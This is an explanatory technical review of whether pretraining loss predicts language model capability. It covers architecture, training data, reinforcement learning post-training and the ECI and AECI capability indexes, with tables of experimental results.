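Models that reach the lowest possible loss all agree on the probability of each word, so their predictions on this kind of text are identical. They differ in how they represent the sentence internally, which shows only when someone trains a classifier on top or fine-tunes the model. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well a base model responds to further training than of what it does when prompted.

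Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the parameters. A small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but barely changes it at a flat one. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions, so a lower trace means a flatter minimum.

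Ordinary training tends to drift toward flat minima. Each step uses a small random batch of text, and because text is partly unpredictable, the steps keep jolting the parameters even when the loss can't fall further. For plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, Liu and colleagues prove that the parameters then move as follows:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right]$$

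Here θ stands for the parameters, and the subscript Γ restricts movement to the set of parameter settings with the lowest loss. The parameters move toward lower total curvature while the loss stays the same, which would explain why longer training helps. The effect of model size is also consistent with this explanation. A large network can reproduce any smaller one exactly, so it has all the smaller network's minima plus others, some of them flatter.

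The measurements are consistent with this account. Curvature was 8.0 for a normally trained model and 19.3 for a spoiled one, and it fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models trained on the grammar text got larger. But the proof applies to plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer. A correlation between flatness and accuracy also doesn't show that one causes the other.

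Liu and colleagues prove a direct connection between flatness and performance on new inputs only in a toy case, where a one-layer network fills in a missing bracket in a balanced string. The network can count opening and closing brackets, or it can combine a large number of random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions reach the lowest possible loss. The counting solution is the flattest, and it works on unbalanced strings, which the network never saw in training.

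Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, report a similar effect on real text, with models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining text comes from several sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and training minimizes the average loss over all of them. The result can be a setting that is close to the best one for each source, or a compromise that is far from all of them. For a new task T, they approximate the loss at the trained parameters θ as

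$$L_T(\theta) = L_T(\theta_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_T \rVert^2 \cdot s$$

where θ_T is the nearest setting that is best for the task and s is the sharpness of the loss in that direction. Flatness makes s small. Chen and colleagues instead reduce the distance, with an optimizer that favors settings where the different sources pull the parameters in similar directions. Their 3-billion-parameter model had nearly the same pretraining loss as one trained normally, but its accuracy was 15% higher on the math word problems of GSM8K, 8% higher on MATH500 and 4% higher on HumanEval, a programming test. On text unlike the training data its loss was 0.012 lower, so the two models were equal only on the text used for the comparison.

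Differences in accuracy between small models can also be noise. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two 130-million-parameter models whose losses differed by 0.017 because of the optimizer. Their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%, and most of the differences on individual tasks were small enough to be due to chance.

### Stored facts and computation in one average

Architecture has clearer effects than the optimizer. Some tokens are hard to predict because the model has to have stored a fact, such as a person's birthplace. Others are hard because the model has to work something out from the preceding text, such as the sum of two numbers. Pretraining loss averages over both kinds, so a model can be worse at one and better at the other without any change in its loss. Here is a case with invented numbers:

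| | Share of tokens | Model A: loss | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that need a stored fact | 10% | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Tokens that need a step of computation | 2% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All other tokens | 88% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Average | | 1.982 | 1.982 |

Model A typically gives the correct fact a probability of 5.0% and model B gives it 4.6%, a difference that few tests would detect. For the correct result of a computation step, the typical probabilities are 61% for model A and 90% for model B. If a problem takes five such steps, model A gets all five right 8% of the time and model B 61%.

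Computation tokens are rare in this example, so slightly higher loss on fact tokens is enough to offset much lower loss on computation tokens. If real text is similar, models with equal loss should get similar scores on recall tests but sometimes very different scores on mathematics tests.

A model's architecture can favor recall or reasoning, because parameters store facts, while reasoning takes successive operations on the text at hand. Researchers have tried adding parameters without adding computation per token, which should favor recall, and adding computation without adding parameters, which should favor reasoning.

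### Sparse models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If it picks two of 64 experts, 97% are inactive for that token. This share is the model's sparsity. Adding experts gives the model more room to store facts but hardly changes the computation per token.

Sparsity is popular because it lowers the loss. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models at seven sparsity levels from 0% to 98% and found that, for a fixed training budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same result from new training runs.

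Abnar and colleagues then compared the scores of models with equal loss. On language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the models scored similarly whatever their sparsity. On reading comprehension, where a model has to work out the answer from a passage, sparser models did worse than denser ones. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token when they answer, but say that this needs further analysis. In support, they found that sparse models gained more than dense ones from writing out a chain of thought, which lets a model do more computation before it answers.

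Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a larger effect. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, all on the same 125 billion tokens. Scores on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, and on HellaSwag followed the training loss and hardly depended on sparsity. On GSM8K and a variant of it, models with the same training loss did better if they used more experts per token.

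When Nakamura and colleagues added experts but kept the number of active ones fixed, the loss kept falling. Beyond a certain number of experts, however, models with lower loss did worse on the math problems. Loss on held-out text was still improving, so the models weren't merely memorizing their training text. The same pattern appeared on programming tests in a separate set of models, which were trained mostly on code.

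The trade between facts and computation can explain why sparse models reason worse at equal loss, but not why adding experts lowers math scores. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts also leaves each one with too little data, because the same 125 billion tokens are divided among more of them. Math scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters. They acknowledge that if lack of data is the cause, the decline would start at a larger number of experts in models trained on more text. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because models with more active experts did better even at the same number of tokens per parameter.

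### Looped and stacked models

A looped model runs the text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. On a simple task, the extra computation can largely make up for having fewer parameters. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. A network with a single layer never got a sum of 32 numbers right. The same layer applied 12 times was right 99.6% of the time, nearly as good as an ordinary 12-layer network with 12 times as many parameters.

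They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The reference model had 24 layers and a billion parameters. Each looped model had fewer layers and reused them until the text had passed through 24. The version with 12 layers used twice had a perplexity of 7.90, worse than the reference model's 7.40. It also scored lower on recalling facts, with 9.3% against 11.2%. But it solved 34.3% of the math word problems, compared with 29.3% for the reference model.

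Compared with a plain 12-layer model, looping closed 34% of the gap to the reference model in perplexity and 37% in recall. Recall thus improved about as much as expected from the loss, while mathematics improved far more. The pattern was weaker when only four layers were looped six times. Looping then closed 48% of the gap in perplexity, 52% in recall and 77% in mathematics.

The looped models don't have the same loss as the reference model, so Saunshi and colleagues also plotted scores against loss during training. At the same loss, the looped and ordinary models scored almost the same on recall, but the looped models scored higher on math problems and questions about a passage.

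Another of their experiments compares models at almost equal loss. They trained the 24-layer model again with a penalty that made successive blocks of four layers similar, so that it resembled a looped model but kept all its parameters. Its perplexity was 7.38, against 7.40 without the penalty, a difference in loss of less than 0.003. It solved 36.4% of the math problems, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary model. This was the best of five versions of the penalty, but the other four also beat the ordinary model, scoring between 31.0% and 32.8%.

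Training can produce this effect even when the finished network has an ordinary architecture. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, started with a shallow network and deepened it in stages by copying its middle layers. This technique, called stacking, makes training faster. The copies remained similar to each other after further training, so the finished network resembled a looped one. Models of each size read the same text in the same order:

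| Parameters | Training | Loss | Recall of facts | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 billion | stacked | 1.999 | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 billion | ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| 2 billion | stacked | 1.929 | 15.7% | 38.2% |
| 8 billion | ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| 8 billion | stacked | 1.844 | 21.8% | 43.1% |

In each pair, the losses differ by 0.003 and recall by less than a percentage point, but the stacked model solves 8 to 11 percentage points more of the math problems. The stacked 2-billion-parameter model also scores higher in math than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, although its loss is 0.088 higher. Estimating its loss from its math score would therefore give a figure at least 0.088 too low, while an estimate from its recall would be about right.

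The math scores in the table come from tests with an external calculator doing the arithmetic. Without it, the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model scored 15.4%, the stacked one 22.5%, and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model 27.3%. Stacking made up only about 60% of the difference between the two ordinary models' scores, which is still a lot given that the stacked and ordinary 2-billion-parameter models have the same loss.

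These scores are noisy. Two 1-billion-parameter models with copied last layers scored 23.5% and 17.3%, though they differed only in their training schedule. But every model with copied middle layers scored at least 27%, and the advantage appeared at all three sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also trained the models on a mixture of filling gaps and continuing text, so the loss isn't quite the usual next-token loss. They say the results also hold for ordinary next-token training.

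The shape of an ordinary network may matter too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 wide layers to one with 256 layers half as wide, both trained on 250 billion tokens. By a rough count (layers times width squared), the two have equally many parameters in their layers and do similar amounts of computation per token. The paper reports that the wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. If the difference is real, performance depends partly on how many operations a model can do one after another, and not only on how many it does in total.

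### How training data moves the line

Developers usually keep their training text secret and change it between models, so a measure of capability has to work for models trained on different data. Researchers study these differences by measuring how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from educational web pages to pure computer code, and kept the rest of the recipe the same. They found that a shifted power law relates a model's loss on its own kind of training text to its loss on a different text:

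$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,\left(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}}\right)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}\mid\text{train}}$$

The bracket is the reducible loss on the training text. K and κ are constants fitted to the data. The last term is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the test text by learning only from the training text. The test text can be ordinary prose or the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. The loss on those answers is the task loss. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that losses on different texts differ by a constant, which is the special case where K and κ are both 1.

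The exponent κ determines whether progress on the training text brings more or less progress elsewhere as models improve. Take K = 1 and lower the reducible loss by 0.1 at two points (the exponents are chosen for illustration):

| Reducible loss on the training text | Fall in test loss if κ = 0.7 | Fall in test loss if κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.058 |

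Brandfonbrener and colleagues mostly found exponents below 1 for benchmark questions, so the same fall in pretraining loss helps more in a better model. When a model trained on web pages is tested on code, the exponent is above 1, so further falls in pretraining loss help less.

Similar laws relate the losses of models trained on different datasets when the paired models have the same number of parameters and training tokens. For these pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. The fitted curves predicted losses well for models trained with 20 times more compute. But the curves depend on estimates of the loss floor, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that errors in these estimates cause many of the failures.

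The last term of the formula matters most for comparing models. It differs between training datasets, and more scale can't remove that difference. A model trained on web pages would be much worse at predicting code than one trained on code, however large it became.

All of this used a single architecture and tokenizer. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined which parts of a recipe move the curve. They started from a Llama model with 417 million parameters and retrained it after changing one thing at a time. Including public models, they compared more than 6,000 checkpoints:

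| Change | Effect on the curve of task loss against loss on general text |
|---|---|
| Training data | large |
| Tokenizer (with loss in bits per byte) | minor |
| Architecture (Llama, GPT or Mamba) | slight |
| Model size, context length, optimizer settings | negligible |

Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token the way Llama does, so their close agreement is surprising.

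Some of their models happen to form an equal-loss comparison. They trained the Llama model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and again on C4, a more general collection. The benchmark figures in the table are task losses, so lower is better throughout:

| Text | Llama, FineWeb-Edu | Llama, C4 | Mamba, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five general collections | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
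| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.24 | 5.33 | 5.04 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 6.25 | 6.34 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 5.26 | 5.63 | 5.69 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 3.96 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Average of the five benchmarks | 4.04 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the data moves the benchmark average by 0.74, while changing the architecture moves it by 0.03, or by 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu. Most of the 0.74 comes from MMLU, where the loss seems unstable. A slightly smaller Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has an MMLU loss of 3.52 instead of 2.24. Without MMLU, the two Llama averages are much closer, at 4.49 and 4.65. The educational pages help with science questions and the general pages with everyday situations.

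The two Llama models also have equal loss only on average. On held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 2.90 and the other has 3.29. On text from C4, the ranking reverses. When models are trained on different data, whether they have equal loss therefore depends on the test text.

A model with lower loss can even do worse on benchmarks. A third Llama model, trained on a mixture called the Pile, had the lowest average loss on general text, at 3.41. But its benchmark average, where lower is better, was 4.68, much worse than the FineWeb-Edu model's 4.04.

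### Whether the findings conflict

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data to similar losses will do about equally well on tasks. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found differences in performance even with the data held fixed. Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things.

Liu and colleagues compared models at the loss floor, where only their internal representations can distinguish them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied small models, each trained on at most about 8 billion tokens. These models were still far above the floor, so their losses varied widely and accounted for most of the variation in task results. The study also measured task loss, which depends only on a model's predictions, and didn't use probes or fine-tuning.

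The effects also differ in magnitude. Larger models gained only 2.0% in probe accuracy on the OPT text, the most realistic of the artificial texts. An effect that small would be hard to see on a graph of thousands of checkpoints where changing the data shifts the whole curve. Model size probably matters little for prompted models trained on real text once loss is known, as Du and colleagues' single curve also suggests.

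The results on sparse, looped and stacked models more seriously challenge Mayilvahanan and colleagues' argument that other architectures are unlikely to shift the curve much. Llama, GPT and Mamba all use nearly every parameter once per token, so the experiments never varied storage and computation separately. None of the nine benchmarks consisted of math word problems. Most tested common sense or knowledge, and Abnar and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues also found that loss predicts results well on such tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention stacking as a likely exception. They also found that some public Llama models did not fit the curve, possibly because they share parameters between their input and output layers.

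Their finding that optimizer settings have a negligible effect holds only for the narrow range they tried: two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. Nakamura and colleagues found that the learning rate and the initial parameters could create a gap between recall and reasoning much like the one sparsity causes. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tried much stronger weight decay and found that models with similar loss can differ after fine-tuning.

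### Which models can share a loss axis

The evidence supports a shared axis for some comparisons and not for others:

| Models compared | Recall and common sense | Mathematics and other multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models of different sizes, same data | one curve | one curve, on less evidence |
| Llama and Mamba, same data | nearly one curve | not tested |
| Models with different sparsity, same data | one curve | separate curves |
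| Looped or stacked models and ordinary ones, same data | nearly one curve | separate curves |
| Models trained on different data | separate curves | probably separate curves |

In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in predicting every token. "One curve" in the first row means that any remaining differences are too small to see in these experiments.

Comparisons between leading developers' models mostly belong in the last row, and often in the third as well. Their training data differs, and many of the flagship models are sparse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. One developer's models over several years have the same problem if the developer changed its data or architecture. Loss can still rank such models roughly correctly when their losses are far apart. But the stacked models show that a gap of 0.088 can be too small to rank models by mathematical performance, even when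 they share their data.

For sparse models, plotting reasoning performance against both loss and the number of active parameters should account for part of the difference. A developer could also report loss separately for tokens that need a stored fact and tokens that need computation, which would have distinguished the two models in the invented example above. However, sorting tokens into these groups is hard for sentences that need both.

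## What post-training adds at a fixed pretraining loss

The stacked and looped models differed before any post-training. Companies release models after post-training, and these can differ much more than the base models they came from. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but the difference in ability between them equals more than a year of progress at the frontier.

### Why the base model's loss misses it

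A developer measures pretraining loss on the base model, so nothing that happens to the model afterwards can change the figure.

Instruction tuning, usually an early step, trains the model on example conversations so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. It has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so it can solve the problem, but too unreliably to be useful. If RL raises the success rate to 70% per attempt, the model becomes useful for that problem. This is roughly what Pachocki means by harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produced.

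RL also teaches models to write long chains of thought, in which they can correct mistakes and try new approaches. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers does far more computation than one that answers immediately, even if both were trained from the same base model. Tools, such as the calculator in the experiments on stacking, can also raise a model's scores without changing its pretraining loss.

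### How ECI and AECI score finished models

Measuring how much post-training adds requires a score for finished models. A single benchmark works poorly because a test that separates the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The method is item response theory, which also underlies many school exams. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, on one scale. In its common form, model m's expected score on benchmark b is

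$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. For two invented benchmarks, both with α = 0.15, the formula gives:

| Capability of the model | Easier benchmark (D = 140) | Harder benchmark (D = 160) |
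|---|---|---|
| 130 | 18% | 1% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 82% | 18% |

If a new model scores 18% on the harder benchmark and has no other results, its estimated capability is 150. Two models can therefore get comparable capability estimates without taking the same tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmarks per model to keep the estimates stable.

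The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 50 to every C and D would not change its output, and neither would doubling every C and D and halving α. Epoch therefore has to fix two points on the scale, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

AECI is Anthropic's version of the public ECI. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced it in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, and it mixes internal and external benchmarks. The two indexes agree within about two points for models from 2024 and early 2025 but differ more for recent ones. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI and 162.5 on the public index, so scores from the two aren't directly comparable.

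### Finished models with the same loss

Kaplan used AECI in December 2026 to argue that loss misses much of what makes models capable. 机器之心 reports the losses and AECI scores, and Epoch AI publishes ECI scores for the same models with 90% intervals:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7) |
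| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The losses are comparable only within one company.

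The three Sonnets have the same loss to three decimals, but the last scores about 11 points higher than the first. The gain from 3.5 to 3.6 is within the margin of error on the public index, but the gain from 3.6 to 3.7 is not. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it was not a reasoning model, which is a model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

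Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their publicly available configurations. That could make Claude look better relative to GPT, but it matters much less for comparisons between models from the same company, which Kaplan relies on. The public index also gives almost the same results.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but their public ECI scores are 137.6 and 158.7. OpenAI released them 14 months apart.

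Open models provide an even cleaner test, because some of them share a base model and so have the same pretraining loss. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. V3 has an ECI of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7, and the intervals don't overlap. In July 2025 Alibaba released two updates of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that doesn't. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0. The two have the same base-model loss, parameter count and pretraining compute, and nearly the same release date.

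These comparisons refute the strong form of the claim about loss for the benchmark scores of finished models, but they don't show that loss is uninformative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher.

The rate implied by that pair, about 3.6 points per 0.01 of loss, doesn't hold for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which is 0.141 below o3's, so at that rate pretraining alone should have put it 50 points above o3. Its AECI is 176.4, only 27 points above o3's, and that gain includes a year and a half of further work on post-training. Part of GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o may have come from better post-training, or a given fall in loss may now add fewer points. Toby Ord's objection to measuring loss on code may also explain part of the shortfall.

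Anthropic's models of 2026 make loss look much better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The model with the lower loss has the higher AECI in 20 of the 21 possible pairs, and the correlation is −0.95. Judging from these seven models alone, loss seems to predict the ability of finished models very well, although it seems to predict nothing among the three Sonnets. But the seven also came out in nearly this order, so Anthropic's post-training was presumably improving as its loss fell, and the table can't show which of the two raised the scores.

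Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The reasoning is that a strong base model does fairly well after ordinary post-training, and better post-training can always add more. There is good evidence that loss doesn't set an upper bound, but the lower bound assumes that post-training works about equally well on every base model with a given loss, which isn't always true.

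### Nineteen open-weight models

Newer models tend to have lower loss, so separating the effect of loss from everything else that improves with time requires exceptions, such as recent models with a high loss. There are many of these because companies that publish their models' weights release small models alongside large ones. Ivanov, at the research group Aether, used them to estimate how fast models improve at a fixed loss.

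The sample is every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro. That leaves 19 models, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than any model's training data, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,L + g\,t$$

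L is the adjusted log-perplexity of the base model, and t is the release date of the finished model, in years. The coefficient g is the number of points a model gains if it comes out a year later with the same loss.

The estimate of g is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the 52% in the title of Ivanov's post, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

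That percentage depends on which frontier trend is used. The trend for all models, open and closed, is steeper. Epoch AI has put it at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and Ivanov cites a version with 16.6. The 6.9 points would be 49% of the first figure or 42% of the second.

Ivanov repeated the analysis with three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made from three datasets, and the result hardly changed. Losses on single datasets agreed less well with each other than losses on the mixtures did. Small changes of method also made little difference. Using models from only one developer changed the estimate more, but the error bars still included 52%. That last check is weak because, with so few models, the error bars are wide enough to include many other values.

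### How a good fit leaves room for a large time effect

In the formula, loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in ECI (R² = 0.90). This fit doesn't show that loss alone measures capability, because Ivanov found that both matter.

It may also seem odd that a fit this good is compatible with 6.9 points a year that loss doesn't capture. The explanation is that the models differ enormously in size, and so in loss, while their dates cover only 18 months. Suppose that the 19 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented figure), that the dates are evenly spread, and that loss and date are unrelated. Evenly spread dates over 18 months have a standard deviation of 0.43 years, which at 6.9 points a year is 3.0 points. The variation then divides like this:

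| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.8 points | 23.5 | 65% |
| Release date | 3.0 points | 8.9 | 25% |
| Everything else | 1.9 points | 3.6 | 10% |
| Total | 6.0 points | 36.0 | 100% |

In this example, release date accounts for a quarter of the variation, and loss alone would have an R² of 0.65. But two models with equal loss from opposite ends of the period differ by more than 10 points. Loss can therefore be a good way to rank a group of small and large models but a poor way to compare this year's model with last year's. In the real sample, newer models probably have lower losses on average, so the variation couldn't be divided so cleanly between loss and release date.

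### What the release date stands for

Ivanov's formula includes the date, not a measure of post-training. The date stands for everything that improved over those 18 months without lowering the loss. Better RL and longer chains of thought are surely large parts of that. But developers may also have put more mathematics into pretraining or changed the architecture, and the experiments with stacked and sparse models show that such changes can alter reasoning at equal loss.

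Some of the 6.9 points may not reflect real ability. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If this optimization increased each year, ECI would rise at a fixed loss even if the models were no more useful.

Another part of the trend may come from distillation, in which developers train a model on answers that a stronger model wrote. Developers do this often, so a small open model can improve because somebody else's base model got better, and this would appear in the regression as progress outside pretraining. How much of the trend this explains is hard to say, but it's a reason to doubt that the leading closed models would show the same rate of progress, since they have no stronger model to learn from.

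There is also reason to expect the opposite, because all 19 models are reasoning models and the sample therefore leaves out the gain from starting to train models to reason. That gain was 15.5 points of AECI from GPT-4o to o1, in about seven months. The 6.9 points describe how fast developers improved a technique they already had. Predicting what post-training might add in the next few years requires guessing whether developers will find another such technique. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their effort elsewhere.

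The formula also assumes that a year of progress adds the same number of points at every loss. RL can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes produces, so a stronger base model, which occasionally succeeds at more problems, might gain more from the same RL. Adding a term for loss multiplied by date could test this, but 19 models are probably too few to estimate that term well.

### Faster progress in loss, steady progress in ECI

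If lower loss and better post-training both raise ability, a sudden speed-up in either should make overall ability rise faster. OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times faster in early 2026, depending on how one fits the trend, but neither ECI nor MCI, a similar index from METR, began to rise faster at that point.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed in a METR research note for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and its capability measures. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and the capability indices do not limit output length. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of long outputs up to 2025 and mostly from better base models since then. To illustrate with invented numbers, better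 use of outputs could have added 12 points a year and lower loss 2 in the first period, then 2 and 12 in the second, for a total of 14 points a year in both.

This would account for the data, but only if progress from RL slowed down just as progress from pretraining sped up. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI moved people and computing power from RL back to pretraining. Techkoll points out that METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A simpler possibility is that loss appears to fall faster partly because of how OpenAI measures it.

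The timing of RL also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the faster ECI trend after mid-2024 was at first confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that this later change came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, though many people attribute it to coding agents that help with AI research.

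The loss data fit this account well for OpenAI, whose ECI rose sharply while its loss stayed at about 0.90. The fit is less clear for Anthropic, because its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Better pretraining could therefore explain some of the change.

### When a lower loss makes post-training worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the base model with the lower loss was the worse model after post-training. The paper compares two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one from after 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and one from after 3 trillion. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after the same instruction tuning it scored over 2% lower than the earlier one on several standard benchmarks.

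They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, which disturbs some of what the model learned in pretraining, and a change of a given size disturbs more in a model that has trained for longer. To test this without fine-tuning, they added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters of small models. The noise did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens.

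Extra pretraining improves the fine-tuned model only if it lowers the pretraining loss by more than it increases the damage from fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.48 but increases the damage from 0.06 to 0.10. The fine-tuned model then has a loss of 2.58 instead of 2.56. Because the loss falls more and more slowly as pretraining continues, extra pretraining can eventually make the fine-tuned model worse.

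Liu and colleagues found that longer training leads to flatter minima, which seems to contradict this result, but their models were already at the loss floor and their probe did not change the parameters. OLMo-1B was still far from any floor, and instruction tuning changed its parameters.

The effect is small next to the gains from RL, and it appeared at an extreme ratio of well over 1,000 training tokens per parameter. If it depends on that ratio, a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 100 trillion tokens to show it. Small models for phones and laptops are more likely to be affected, since developers train them far beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

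In Han and colleagues' later study, models pretrained with stronger weight decay improved more in fine-tuning, so developers may be able to influence how much a base model improves with further training. Pretraining loss alone is not enough to predict which base models will gain the most from post-training.

### Adding a second axis

An obvious remedy is to plot behavior against two quantities, the loss of the base model and some measure P of its post-training:

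$$\text{behavior} \approx f(L, P)$$

A good P is hard to find. Release date worked for Ivanov, but it doesn't explain why one model is better than another from the same month, as with the two Qwen3 updates.

A developer could easily count the compute it uses for RL, but this measure has the same weakness as pretraining compute, probably to a greater degree. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), according to 机器之心. Two companies could use equal compute on tasks of very different quality, and there is no formula for predicting the resulting gains that is as well tested as the Chinchilla law.

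Outsiders can measure, and often control, how many tokens a model writes before it answers. They could therefore plot a finished model on the graph as a curve instead of a point, with separate scores for short and long answers. The curve would show whether METR's hypothesis is right, but it would miss anything post-training teaches that doesn't depend on length, such as following instructions.

Another possible measure is how far a model's ECI score lies above what its loss would predict. On this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be about 11 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation requires only benchmark scores and a loss, with no information about the training. However, the public scores are uncertain by several points, and the measure would include peculiarities of the base model as well as the effects of post-training.

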